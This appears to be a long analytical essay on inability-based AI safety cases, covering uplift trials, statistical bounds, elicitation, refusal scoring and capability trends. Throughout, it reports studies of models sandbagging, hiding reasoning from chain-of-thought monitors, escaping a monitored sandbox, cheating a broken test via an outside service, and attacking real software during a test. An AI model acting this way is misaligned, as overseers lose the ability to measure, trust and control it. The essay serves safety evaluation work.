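| Evaluation setting | It gives none in automated tests where a person can help | The testers drew out its full ability |
| Result | It did not score above a cybersecurity apprentice | Someone has checked the marking |

The technical non-expert might be a data analyst with a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to spare. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. The exercises are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a practice system. They are easy to mark because the solver either finds the string or doesn't.

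The pass mark is harder to justify. To find out what an apprentice would score, testers ideally have real apprentices do the exercises with only a search engine. But volunteers may not try as hard as criminals, and Goemans and colleagues concede that a lack of reliable data on human uplift makes the case less credible.

Goemans and colleagues include automated tests as well as experiments with people, because an attacker with some technical skill could turn the model into an agent that works by itself and might achieve more than the attacker could by chatting with the model. In the test setting for this branch of the argument, a person supervises the agent and gives it hints when it gets stuck, which shows how much outside help it needs.

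The bottom of the branch has a small gap. A model that scores exactly as well as an apprentice passes because it "did not score higher", but it might well raise a non-expert to the apprentice's level, which is what the template means by uplift. A developer could fix this by requiring the model to score lower than the apprentice, preferably much lower. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* warns about this sort of slip in its checklist for inability arguments, using "uplift" as its example of a word whose meaning can shift between the top of a case and the bottom.

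The branch for novel attacks is a bigger problem, because testers cannot write proxy tasks for a method nobody has seen yet. Goemans and colleagues instead have the developer watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the case when one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. They point out two defeaters: the harm may come faster than anyone can respond, and companies have strong incentives not to shut a product down. This part of the case depends on what the company will do rather than on what the model cannot do. Monitoring can show that the company would notice an attack, but not that the risk is absent.

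*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a simulated expert panel to estimate how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold up. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The eighth was 19%, for the defeater that a scheming model could hide its abilities even from testers who trained it to reveal them. Fifty copies of one model probably share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people. The estimates also apply to an unfinished template, and a developer completing it for a real model would be expected to address many of the defeaters.

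### An argument for a real model

OpenAI made a similar argument in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Users can train away such a model's refusals, and OpenAI cannot monitor them or withdraw the model, so the company had to assess what the most capable malicious users could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They removed the model's refusals and trained it further in biology and hacking.

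The extra training helped considerably in biology, although the model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It made little difference in hacking. Without hints, the model failed every attempt on five simulated computer networks, all of which Wallace and colleagues expected a professional to solve. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" capability threshold in either field.

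This is much better evidence than a count of how often the released model refuses, because Wallace and colleagues tested what a determined attacker might turn the model into. But the model failed at hacking mostly because it lacked general competence rather than knowledge of hacking. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools, and gave up on promising approaches too soon. This is worrying because every AI company is trying to remove these faults, and better scaffolding might compensate for some of them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their own scaffolding was simple. Since nobody can recall gpt-oss, the claim that nothing will supply the missing ability has to hold for as long as people keep copies.

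### When one missing step is enough

Suppose a company has built a model called Heron and is worried that someone will use it to stop the cranes at a large port for a week. In the company's risk model, an attacker must complete three steps: get into the port's network, take control of the cranes, and stay unnoticed until it is too late. The table gives invented success rates for different attackers. Each rate assumes that the attacker has completed the earlier steps, so multiplying an attacker's rates gives the chance of completing the whole attack.

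| Attacker | Get in | Take control | Stay unnoticed | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | 1% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Novice with Heron | 60% | 1% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Novice with Heron and a second tool | 60% | 30% | 50% | 9% |
| Crane engineer alone | 1% | 80% | 5% | 0.04% |
| Crane engineer with Heron | 60% | 80% | 50% | 24% |

Heron is good at two of the steps, but a novice who uses it almost always fails because neither the novice nor Heron can control the cranes. If the success rate for that step were exactly zero, the attack would fail even if Heron were perfect at the other two. The company could then base its safety case on this one inability, provided that the step is necessary and the attacker cannot get the missing skill elsewhere.

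A crane engineer already has the crane skills that Heron lacks, and Heron raises the engineer's chance of success from 0.04% to 24%, a 600-fold increase. A novice could partly fill the same gap with a second tool, such as a specialised program for industrial machinery. The company therefore has to consider which people and tools Heron might be used with, as well as what Heron can do alone.

In their cyber template, Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities, because a model that fails at these is unlikely to be dangerous in the others. This reasoning is sensible when the model does all the work, but it can fail when the model assists a person, because a model that is useless to a novice may still be very useful to a specialist who can supply what it lacks.

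Persistence can also make up for limited capability. A novice who could make 100 independent attempts at the cranes, each with a 1% chance, would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Whether the attacker can keep trying depends on the consequences of failure, and at the port the first few failures might set off an alarm. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage this when privately searching public code for flaws, but that it would probably deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

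### Is the ability really necessary?

The company assumed that an attacker has to take control of the cranes. But the cranes would also stop if someone cut off the port's electricity. Heron's failure with cranes would be irrelevant to that attack, and the company would need a separate risk model for it.

Necessity is hard to establish because it is a claim about every possible route, including those that nobody has thought of or that attackers keep to themselves. Goemans and colleagues note that governments sometimes keep attack methods secret for national security reasons, so a developer working from public sources may have an incomplete list. They suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities.

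An ability may also be necessary for causing harm only while the defences work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges Google DeepMind's premise that a misaligned model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. It cites the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 and a bad software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012. Neither involved stealth; ordinary checks failed to catch the mistakes. A model would likewise need no skill to stay unnoticed if staff ignored the alarms it triggered.

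The argument is stronger when using capability C is part of the harm itself. For example, nobody can exploit an unknown flaw without finding it or learning of it from someone who has. Stealth, planning and persuasion usually help an attacker, but it is much harder to show that every attack requires them.

### Several weak abilities

A developer that sets a separate threshold for each ability can miss a danger that comes from several abilities combined. Suppose the company decides that Heron is safe as long as it scores below 70% at every step, and a later version scores 65% at each of the three. That version crosses no threshold but would complete the whole attack about 27% of the time, slightly more often than the crane engineer did with the original Heron. Separate thresholds can also overstate the danger, since a model that scores 95% at two steps and zero at a necessary third would cross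 two thresholds and still be unable to carry out the attack alone.

Goemans and colleagues list a version of this problem as a defeater, because combined scores from several sets of exercises may not capture how abilities interact in a real attack. One remedy is to test the whole chain, as Wallace and colleagues did with their simulated networks. These tests are more expensive, and the simulated networks were still simpler than a real company's systems.

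The abilities may also be split between different models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that two models together could produce code with deliberate security flaws 43% of the time, while neither managed more than about 3% alone. A developer cannot test its model with every other model, especially those that come out later. It could at least test with the best downloadable models and repeat the tests when better ones are released.

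### One user and ten million

Most capability tests measure what one person can do with a model, but the company wants to release Heron to ten million people. Suppose ten of them are novices who will try to attack a port, and one is a crane engineer who will also try. At the rates in the table, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.03 for the ten novices combined and 0.24 for the engineer. The engineer accounts for eight times as much risk as all the novices, and a study with a few dozen ordinary volunteers would almost certainly not include a crane engineer.

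AI may also help attackers do more of what they can already do. A criminal gang that attacks one port a month might attack twenty if Heron did the routine work. Under the template's definition, this is not uplift, because nobody in the gang has risen to a higher tier. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers skill but not the scale or frequency of attacks. This is a serious omission, because Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations. A developer could add risk models for skilled attackers and measure how much time the AI saves them.

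The inability argument makes users' motives irrelevant only if an attacker's chance of success with the model is zero, because then any number of attempts will fail. If the chance is merely small, the company has to estimate how many people will try and what skills they have. The AI Security Institute similarly says that as test scores approach the threshold, developers should have less confidence in an inability argument and start adding claims about safeguards.

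## Evidence that a model lacks a capability

A model may fail a test because it lacks the capability, but also because of a poor prompt, a missing tool, a refusal, bad luck, deliberate underperformance or a broken test. AISI staff once ran a hacking test that was impossible to solve because they had misconfigured it by accident. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to get at the institute's test systems, which set off a security alert. If the model had given up instead, its failure would have looked like inability.

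Developers who cite failures as evidence have to rule out these other explanations. It helps if a person first solves the task in exactly the setup the model will get. This check would have exposed AISI's mistake. Luck is also fairly easy to deal with, because statistics can show how much of a set of failures it could explain.

### What zero successes prove

Let p be the probability that a model succeeds each time it attempts a task. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen n failures and no successes can ask how large p could be before such a run became very unlikely, say 5%:

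(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is no higher than about 3/n.

If a model fails all 60 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3/60, or 5%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures with no successes. A single success in 60 attempts would raise the bound to about 8% and disprove any claim that the model can't do the task at all.

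A model with a 5% success rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. So 60 failures in the laboratory cannot exclude the possibility that an attacker who also tries 60 times will almost certainly succeed. This is the pessimistic end of what the evidence allows. If the testers had considered every success rate equally likely before the test, they should conclude after 60 failures that the attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

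Small success rates matter even more when many people have access. If 10,000 users each make one attempt and the success rate is 0.1%, about ten will succeed. The multi-turn jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) account for repeated attempts. At a budget of n attacks, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is easy for testers to violate. Sixty failures might come from running a model ten times on each of six tasks. If the model would always fail or always succeed at a given task, the repeats add no information, and the testers have only six observations. Six failures give an upper bound of about 39% on the share of such tasks that the model can do. The bound also applies only to the setup tested, so a model that fails three thousand times with a bad prompt might still succeed on the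 first try with a good one.

### What each kind of test can rule out

Automated benchmarks are the easiest evidence to collect. A computer can give a model hundreds of questions and mark the answers overnight, and a very poor score makes it unlikely that the model has the knowledge being tested. Deciding what counts as a poor score takes more work. To set a threshold for 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs answer them too and used the 80th percentile of their scores, which was 54%. GPT-6 Astra scored 45% even under the most generous marking. But with only 108 questions, the sampling error is about plus or minus 9 percentage points, so Astra's true rate on questions like these could be about as high as the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because it is based on only 19 people.

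In long agent tasks, the model gets tools and a goal and works by itself, perhaps for hours. Failure is evidence that the model could not carry out an attack without help, which exam questions cannot provide. These tests cost much more, because someone has to build a realistic environment, pay for the computing and measure how long people take to do the same work, so testers tend to have few of them. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss on five simulated networks, and failing at all five puts an upper bound of about 45% on the share of similar networks that the model could break into.

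Expert red-teaming can rule out more, because skilled people can correct the model's mistakes and supply what it lacks. Anthropic gave participants 16 hours with Claude Mythos 5.2 to work on one of two demanding scenarios, one of which involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), no report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5.

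With 16 participants in each scenario, the exercise may have used about 500 hours of expert time, yet it covered only two scenarios and had no comparison group. Most participants (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) thought they could not have finished in time without the model, but people can be quite wrong about how much a tool helped them. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably falls short of Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but wants to know what score would have crossed it. That seems a fair complaint, because almost any result can be taken as evidence of inability if the developer has not chosen a mark in advance.

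Trials with a comparison group directly measure how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly give some participants the model and others only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets. Such a trial can rule out help above a certain size for the kind of person tested, but it needs many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a model doubles novices' success rate from 10% to 20%, researchers need about 200 participants in each group. If they recruit 30 per group and nobody succeeds in either, the success rate with the model could still be almost 10%.

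METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a related design. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them all eight hours of active working time on the same programming task. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A developer could use this design to show that a new model helps no more than its predecessor. But both groups had a model, so the pilot does not measure how much either one helps compared with no model.

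Monitoring a deployed model covers far more attempts than laboratory testing can. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers also exchange information about threats with governments and industry bodies. A long period without incidents can show that harm is not already common. But this evidence comes too late to support the first release, and because it is collected with the model's safeguards on, developers can learn little from it about what the model could do without them.

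Observers also miss some successes. If they detect only one in ten, they need ten times as many attempts to get the same bound, and they have to know their detection rate. AISI had this problem when it used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated in its tests. It estimated how many cases the monitor missed and described its counts as lower bounds.

### Getting the most out of a model

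A weak test setup can make a capable model look incapable. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on its reasoning test, ARC-AGI-3, with one harness and 99% with another. A harness is the software that connects the model to the test. If a developer had set a capability threshold of 80% on a test like this, the choice of harness would have determined whether the model was classed as dangerous.

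Elicitation can close much of this gap. Testers can try many prompts, give the model a code interpreter or web search, let it work for longer, or take the best of several attempts. They can also write better scaffolding, which made a large difference in *AI4AI at Test-Time*. Practical faults can also lower a model's performance. The expert teams who worked with Mythos 5.2 reported significant operational problems, some of which came from the product and its tools, not necessarily from the model. Attackers might not have these problems, or might fix them.

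Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, can remove refusals and teach the model the format of a task. It may also bring out knowledge that no prompt would. Fine-tuning helped gpt-oss much more in biology than in hacking, so testers who had relied on prompts would have underestimated the model in biology and been about right in hacking, without knowing which estimate was too low.

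However hard testers try, someone else may later elicit better performance from the model. OpenAI describes its results for Astra as a lower bound on what the model can do, because more prompting, training or time might elicit more. An argument that a model lacks a capability needs an upper bound. OpenAI nevertheless concludes from four tests, all with results below its "Critical" threshold for biology, that it does not need to treat Astra as Critical in that field. The conclusion may well be right, but it assumes that Astra would not reach the threshold with better elicitation. Developers could support this assumption by reporting how the score changed as they put in more effort, since a score that was still rising when they stopped would show that they had not found the limit.

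### Counting refusals

A model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens gets no marks for it, although it may know the answer. OpenAI handles this by reporting two scores. One counts only correct answers. The other also counts refusals as successes, along with "safe completions", in which the model answers but holds back the dangerous part. These are Astra's results on the four tests of laboratory skill that OpenAI uses for its "High" threshold in biology:

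| Test | Questions | Correct answers only | Refusals count as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

Whether Astra reaches the threshold on the tacit knowledge test, which covers things people usually learn only by doing the work, depends on how refusals and partial answers are scored. Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers out of 60, plus 16 refusals or partial answers. It would need 10 of those 16 to reach the threshold. If it had guessed among the four options, it would have got about four more right and scored 70%. If it had answered them as accurately as the other 44, it would have scored about 86%. The refusals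 alone are not enough to determine which estimate is closer to the truth.

OpenAI would rather overestimate what the model can do than underestimate it. A false alarm leads the company to apply unnecessary safeguards, whereas a missed ability could lead it to release a dangerous model without safeguards. This is the right preference for an inability argument, especially because jailbreaks or further training can remove refusals.

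Adjusting scores for refusals makes models hard to compare, because a model that learns to refuse more will appear to have become more capable. Astra refused more often than its predecessors, and OpenAI attributes some very large jumps in its scores mostly to safety training. A LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, also calls the few large jumps likely artifacts of the adjustment. Developers can avoid the problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. OpenAI did this for dangerous topics in its tests for the Critical threshold, and it is probably the better method wherever it is feasible.

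Testers sometimes exclude refusals from their results. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes an experiment in which models were asked to escape a simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment) while a monitor watched their actions. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reported the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). A pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. It escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the rest, or about 16% of all runs. The 45% is the better estimate of what the model can do when it tries, because the 16% also counts the runs in which this version refused.

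### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging is harder to detect than refusal. A sandbagging model's deliberate wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes, so testers may not realise that they need to adjust for them.

Most research on sandbagging studies models that were told or trained to do it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025) found that models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to. It had found no evidence yet of models doing so spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026).

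In the same month, AISI published the results of an auditing game that evaluated ten ways to detect sandbagging. A red team trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a blue team could not reliably identify which ones, partly because a sandbagger can imitate a weaker model very well. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task worked better, restoring the sandbaggers' full performance. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This hardly matters for an inability argument, because the developer needs to know what the model can do, not whether it was sandbagging. One demonstration might not be enough for a model that had learned to sandbag by itself.

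OpenAI tested how well Astra could sandbag without detection, using 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of dangerous knowledge, with three samples of each. When told to underperform, both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. A developer who treated a score below 75% as evidence that a model lacked this knowledge would have been wrong about both models.

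A second AI model then monitored their chains of thought, the reasoning that models write before they answer, for signs of sandbagging. When the models were also instructed to evade detection, the monitor caught nearly 100% of Sol's sandbagged questions but fewer than 11% of Astra's. It caught none of Astra's sandbagging on a set of 50 programming tasks. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

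A year earlier, reading a model's reasoning had been a main source of reassurance. In *Progress Report* (2025), AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR further confidence that the test results weren't misleading. The checklist could still be useful, but written reasoning is weaker evidence when a model can control what it writes or can solve problems without writing its reasoning down. AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning down, Astra can solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol, though some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor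 are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, without asking it to evade the monitor, Astra did not hide what it was doing. OpenAI also asked it to solve difficult maths problems secretly while writing software, and a monitor that could see everything always detected this. Sandbagging that takes a lot of planning might therefore still be detectable, but picking the wrong option in a multiple-choice test takes very little planning.

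Developers sometimes respond by arguing that their models are not good enough at deception to fool the testers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about misaligned models with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists the possibility that this claim is wrong among its limitations. The claim is itself an inability argument, and it risks being circular because a model that is good at hiding its abilities could hide that one too. OpenAI found some support for this worry. When it asked Astra to be less monitorable during a test of monitorability, the monitor's detection rate fell.

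### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or suspects, that it is in a test. It has become very common, although researchers measure it in different ways:

| Model | Finding | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Privately considered that it might be in a test | About 29% of transcripts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Awareness shaped a choice in Anthropic's behavioural audit | 32% of transcripts |
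| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (pre-release) | Considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, in an AISI test | 96% of runs |

The figure for Mythos Preview comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the audit figures. In the audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states examined each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. The 96% is from AISI's December study, which counted any case where the model thought about the possibility that it was being evaluated, so the table does not show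 a rise from 29% to 96%. The four audit figures are comparable, and the newest model has the highest.

A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens behavioural tests more than other kinds of evidence. For example, a model might sabotage its work half the time when it thinks nobody is checking, and never when it suspects a test. If it never suspected a test, five runs would give testers at least a 95% chance of catching it. If it suspected a test in 96% of runs, it would sabotage its work in only 2% of them, and testers would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance, while if it always suspected a test, they would never catch it this way.

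Real models may not be like this, since a model can suspect a test and behave normally anyway. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than any other model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Until someone settles this, good behaviour in a test is rather weak evidence of good behaviour outside it.

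Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which the model attacked real people's software during a hacking test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

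Capability tests are less affected by a model's awareness that it is being tested. A model that recognises a hacking exercise and still does its best gives a valid result. Awareness might even help, since a model that thinks its targets are simulated may be more willing to attack them. But if the model also has a reason to do badly, it can use that awareness to decide when to sandbag. This undermines the second premise of the inability argument, that the tests would have revealed the ability.

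Testers can also train a model to succeed at a dangerous task and see how far it gets, whether or not it knows it is being tested. The same approach does not work for behaviour, because training a model to behave well in tests does not show how it behaves elsewhere. Evaluation awareness therefore weakens trustworthiness arguments much more than inability arguments. Control arguments fall in between, because they depend partly on whether a model could evade its monitors if it tried.

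### When models outgrow the tests

A test can measure a model's ability only if the model passes some of it and fails the rest. Once a model passes nearly everything, the test is saturated. The developer can still conclude that the model can do tasks as hard as the hardest in the test, but can't use the results to argue for an upper limit on its ability. OpenAI thinks two of its four tests for the High threshold in biology may have reached this point, and is considering retiring them.

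The same thing happened to METR's "time horizon", one of the best-known measures of AI ability. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. In the same period Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that only 19 of the software tasks would have taken people more than eight hours, and that many of the long tasks had guessed times instead of measured ones. If a developer had set a capability threshold at 40 hours, METR's result could not have shown which side of it the model was on.

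Measuring capability in task time also makes safety margins hard to judge. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer with a threshold at 30 minutes and a model at 3 might think it had a large safety margin when it had hardly any. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times about as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

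On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. They added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that depend on judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

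These failures let testers find the limits of the models' abilities again, at least for this kind of work. But people have to mark the results, which is slow and leaves more room for disagreement. It is also harder to check that the failures are genuine, because models now fail most clearly at the tasks where elicitation is hardest. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a computer can mark the answers, so testers cannot easily use it to find out whether a model could have designed a good test with more training.

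METR also had little evidence to draw on when it assessed Mythos 5.2 before release. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of its strong performance on one task and what Anthropic disclosed in a questionnaire and an interview. METR also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this. An outsider who doubts the task result can ask to rerun the task, but has no comparable way to check what Anthropic's researcher told METR.

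## How long a limit lasts at different rates of progress

Even a correctly measured capability limit holds only for a limited time, because people learn to get more out of a released model even though its weights stay the same, and the developer is usually already training a stronger one. A safety case that relies on what a model cannot do therefore needs an end date, which depends on how far the model is below the capability threshold and how fast that gap is closing.

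### Working out the end date

Suppose a developer measures ability as METR does, by a model's time horizon in hours. Call the measured ability H, the capability threshold H\*, and the doubling time D, the number of months in which ability doubles. Testers rarely get the best out of a model, so the developer also assumes that its real ability is e doublings higher than they measured. After t months, ability could then be as high as

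H × 2^e × 2^(t/D)

The case expires when this equals H\*. Dividing by H and taking logarithms to base 2 gives log2(H\*/H) = e + t/D, so the validity period is

t = D × (log2(H\*/H) − e)

If H is 10 hours and H\* is 160 hours, the threshold is 16 times the measured ability, or four doublings away. With e = 1, the elicitation allowance uses up one of the four. The remaining three take 21 months if ability doubles every 7 months, 12 months if it doubles every 4, and 6 months if it doubles every 2. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes steady growth, so it fails if progress jumps.

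The right value of D depends on what the case covers. If it covers only one released model, D should reflect how quickly outsiders get more out of the same weights through better scaffolding, tools and training. If it also covers the company's next models, D should reflect how quickly new models improve. New models benefit from better scaffolding too, so their doubling time is probably shorter.

Errors in the time horizon H can matter more than errors in the doubling time D. When ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's time horizons, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would change the 12-month period by about a month. But the systematic error that could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, would change it by almost five months. The uncertainty can be much larger for a single recent model. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from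 5.3 to 66 hours. With the same threshold and allowance and a doubling time of four months, a case for that model might last anywhere from one to 16 months.

A model with a 10-hour time horizon can also complete some longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a 5% chance of success at a dangerous task is too high, the developer should define H as the length of task the model completes 5% of the time. This makes H larger, so the case expires sooner.

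Testing and review also use up part of the validity period. One time horizon evaluation takes METR at least a week or two. Outside review of a whole argument can take months. METR's review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July and was published on 5 November. If ability doubles every four months, it nearly doubled between those dates.

### Four rates of progress

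The formula can be rearranged to give the margin a developer needs. For a safety case to last 12 months, measured ability must be at least 12/D + e doublings below the threshold. The margins below assume e = 1.

| Rate of progress | Can the developer write an inability case? | How often must it be redone? | Margin for a one-year case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: ability doubles every 7 months | Yes, for any harm the model is clearly unable to cause | About once a year | Threshold 7 times measured ability |
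| Steady and fast: every 4 months | Yes, if the model is well below the threshold | Every six months, and for each major model | 16 times |
| Speeded by AI research: the first doubling takes 4 months, each later one 20% less | Only if the model is very far below the threshold | Every two or three months, with a new estimate of D | About 34 times |
| Sudden jumps | Yes for a model already tested, no for the next one | Before anyone uses a new model, including staff | At least the largest plausible jump, plus the allowance |

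The retesting intervals are rough judgements that leave time to act on a bad result. With slow progress, the 10-hour model in the example has 21 months before its case expires, so a test after one year leaves nine months to prepare safeguards. With steady fast progress, the annual test would fall on the day the case expired.

When progress accelerates, each extra doubling of margin adds less time than the last. In the table's example, three doublings take 4 + 3.2 + 2.56 months, or just under 10 instead of 12. Any number of doublings would take less than 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20 months in total, so on this assumption no margin is large enough for a two-year case. Progress could not accelerate like this forever, but a developer would need a good reason to think it would slow down before reaching the threshold.

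When capability jumps between models, the average rate of progress is nearly useless for predicting how long a limit will last. Suppose a company's models stay at a time horizon of 10 hours for a year and the next one reaches 200. The safety case for the old model was sound until the new one existed, and testing the old model could not have shown when the jump would come. A developer who thinks a new model might be eight times as capable as the last needs three doublings of margin for the jump and one for elicitation, however soon the new model arrives.

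### METR's measurements of progress

METR's best-known trend has become steeper. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for models from 2019 to 2025, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. At these rates, the three remaining doublings in the example would take about 19, 13 and 9 months. A company that used the long-run rate would set an end date about ten months later than one that used the rate since 2024.

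The choice of tasks also affects D. METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. With the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but probably measure a slightly different trend. A safety case should therefore use the growth rate for tasks that resemble the dangerous one, since skill at writing software may grow at a different rate from skill at laboratory work.

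METR's November 2026 update found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America. But METR had warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A model at 16 hours is still 3.3 doublings below a 160-hour threshold, but beyond 16 hours the developer could no longer use these tests to tell how much of that distance was left.

### AI that speeds up AI research

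Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. If growth in task length sped up by a factor of two as well, a doubling time of four months would become two, and the 12-month case would last six months. It would last about nine months at a factor of 1.3 and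 four months at a factor of 3.

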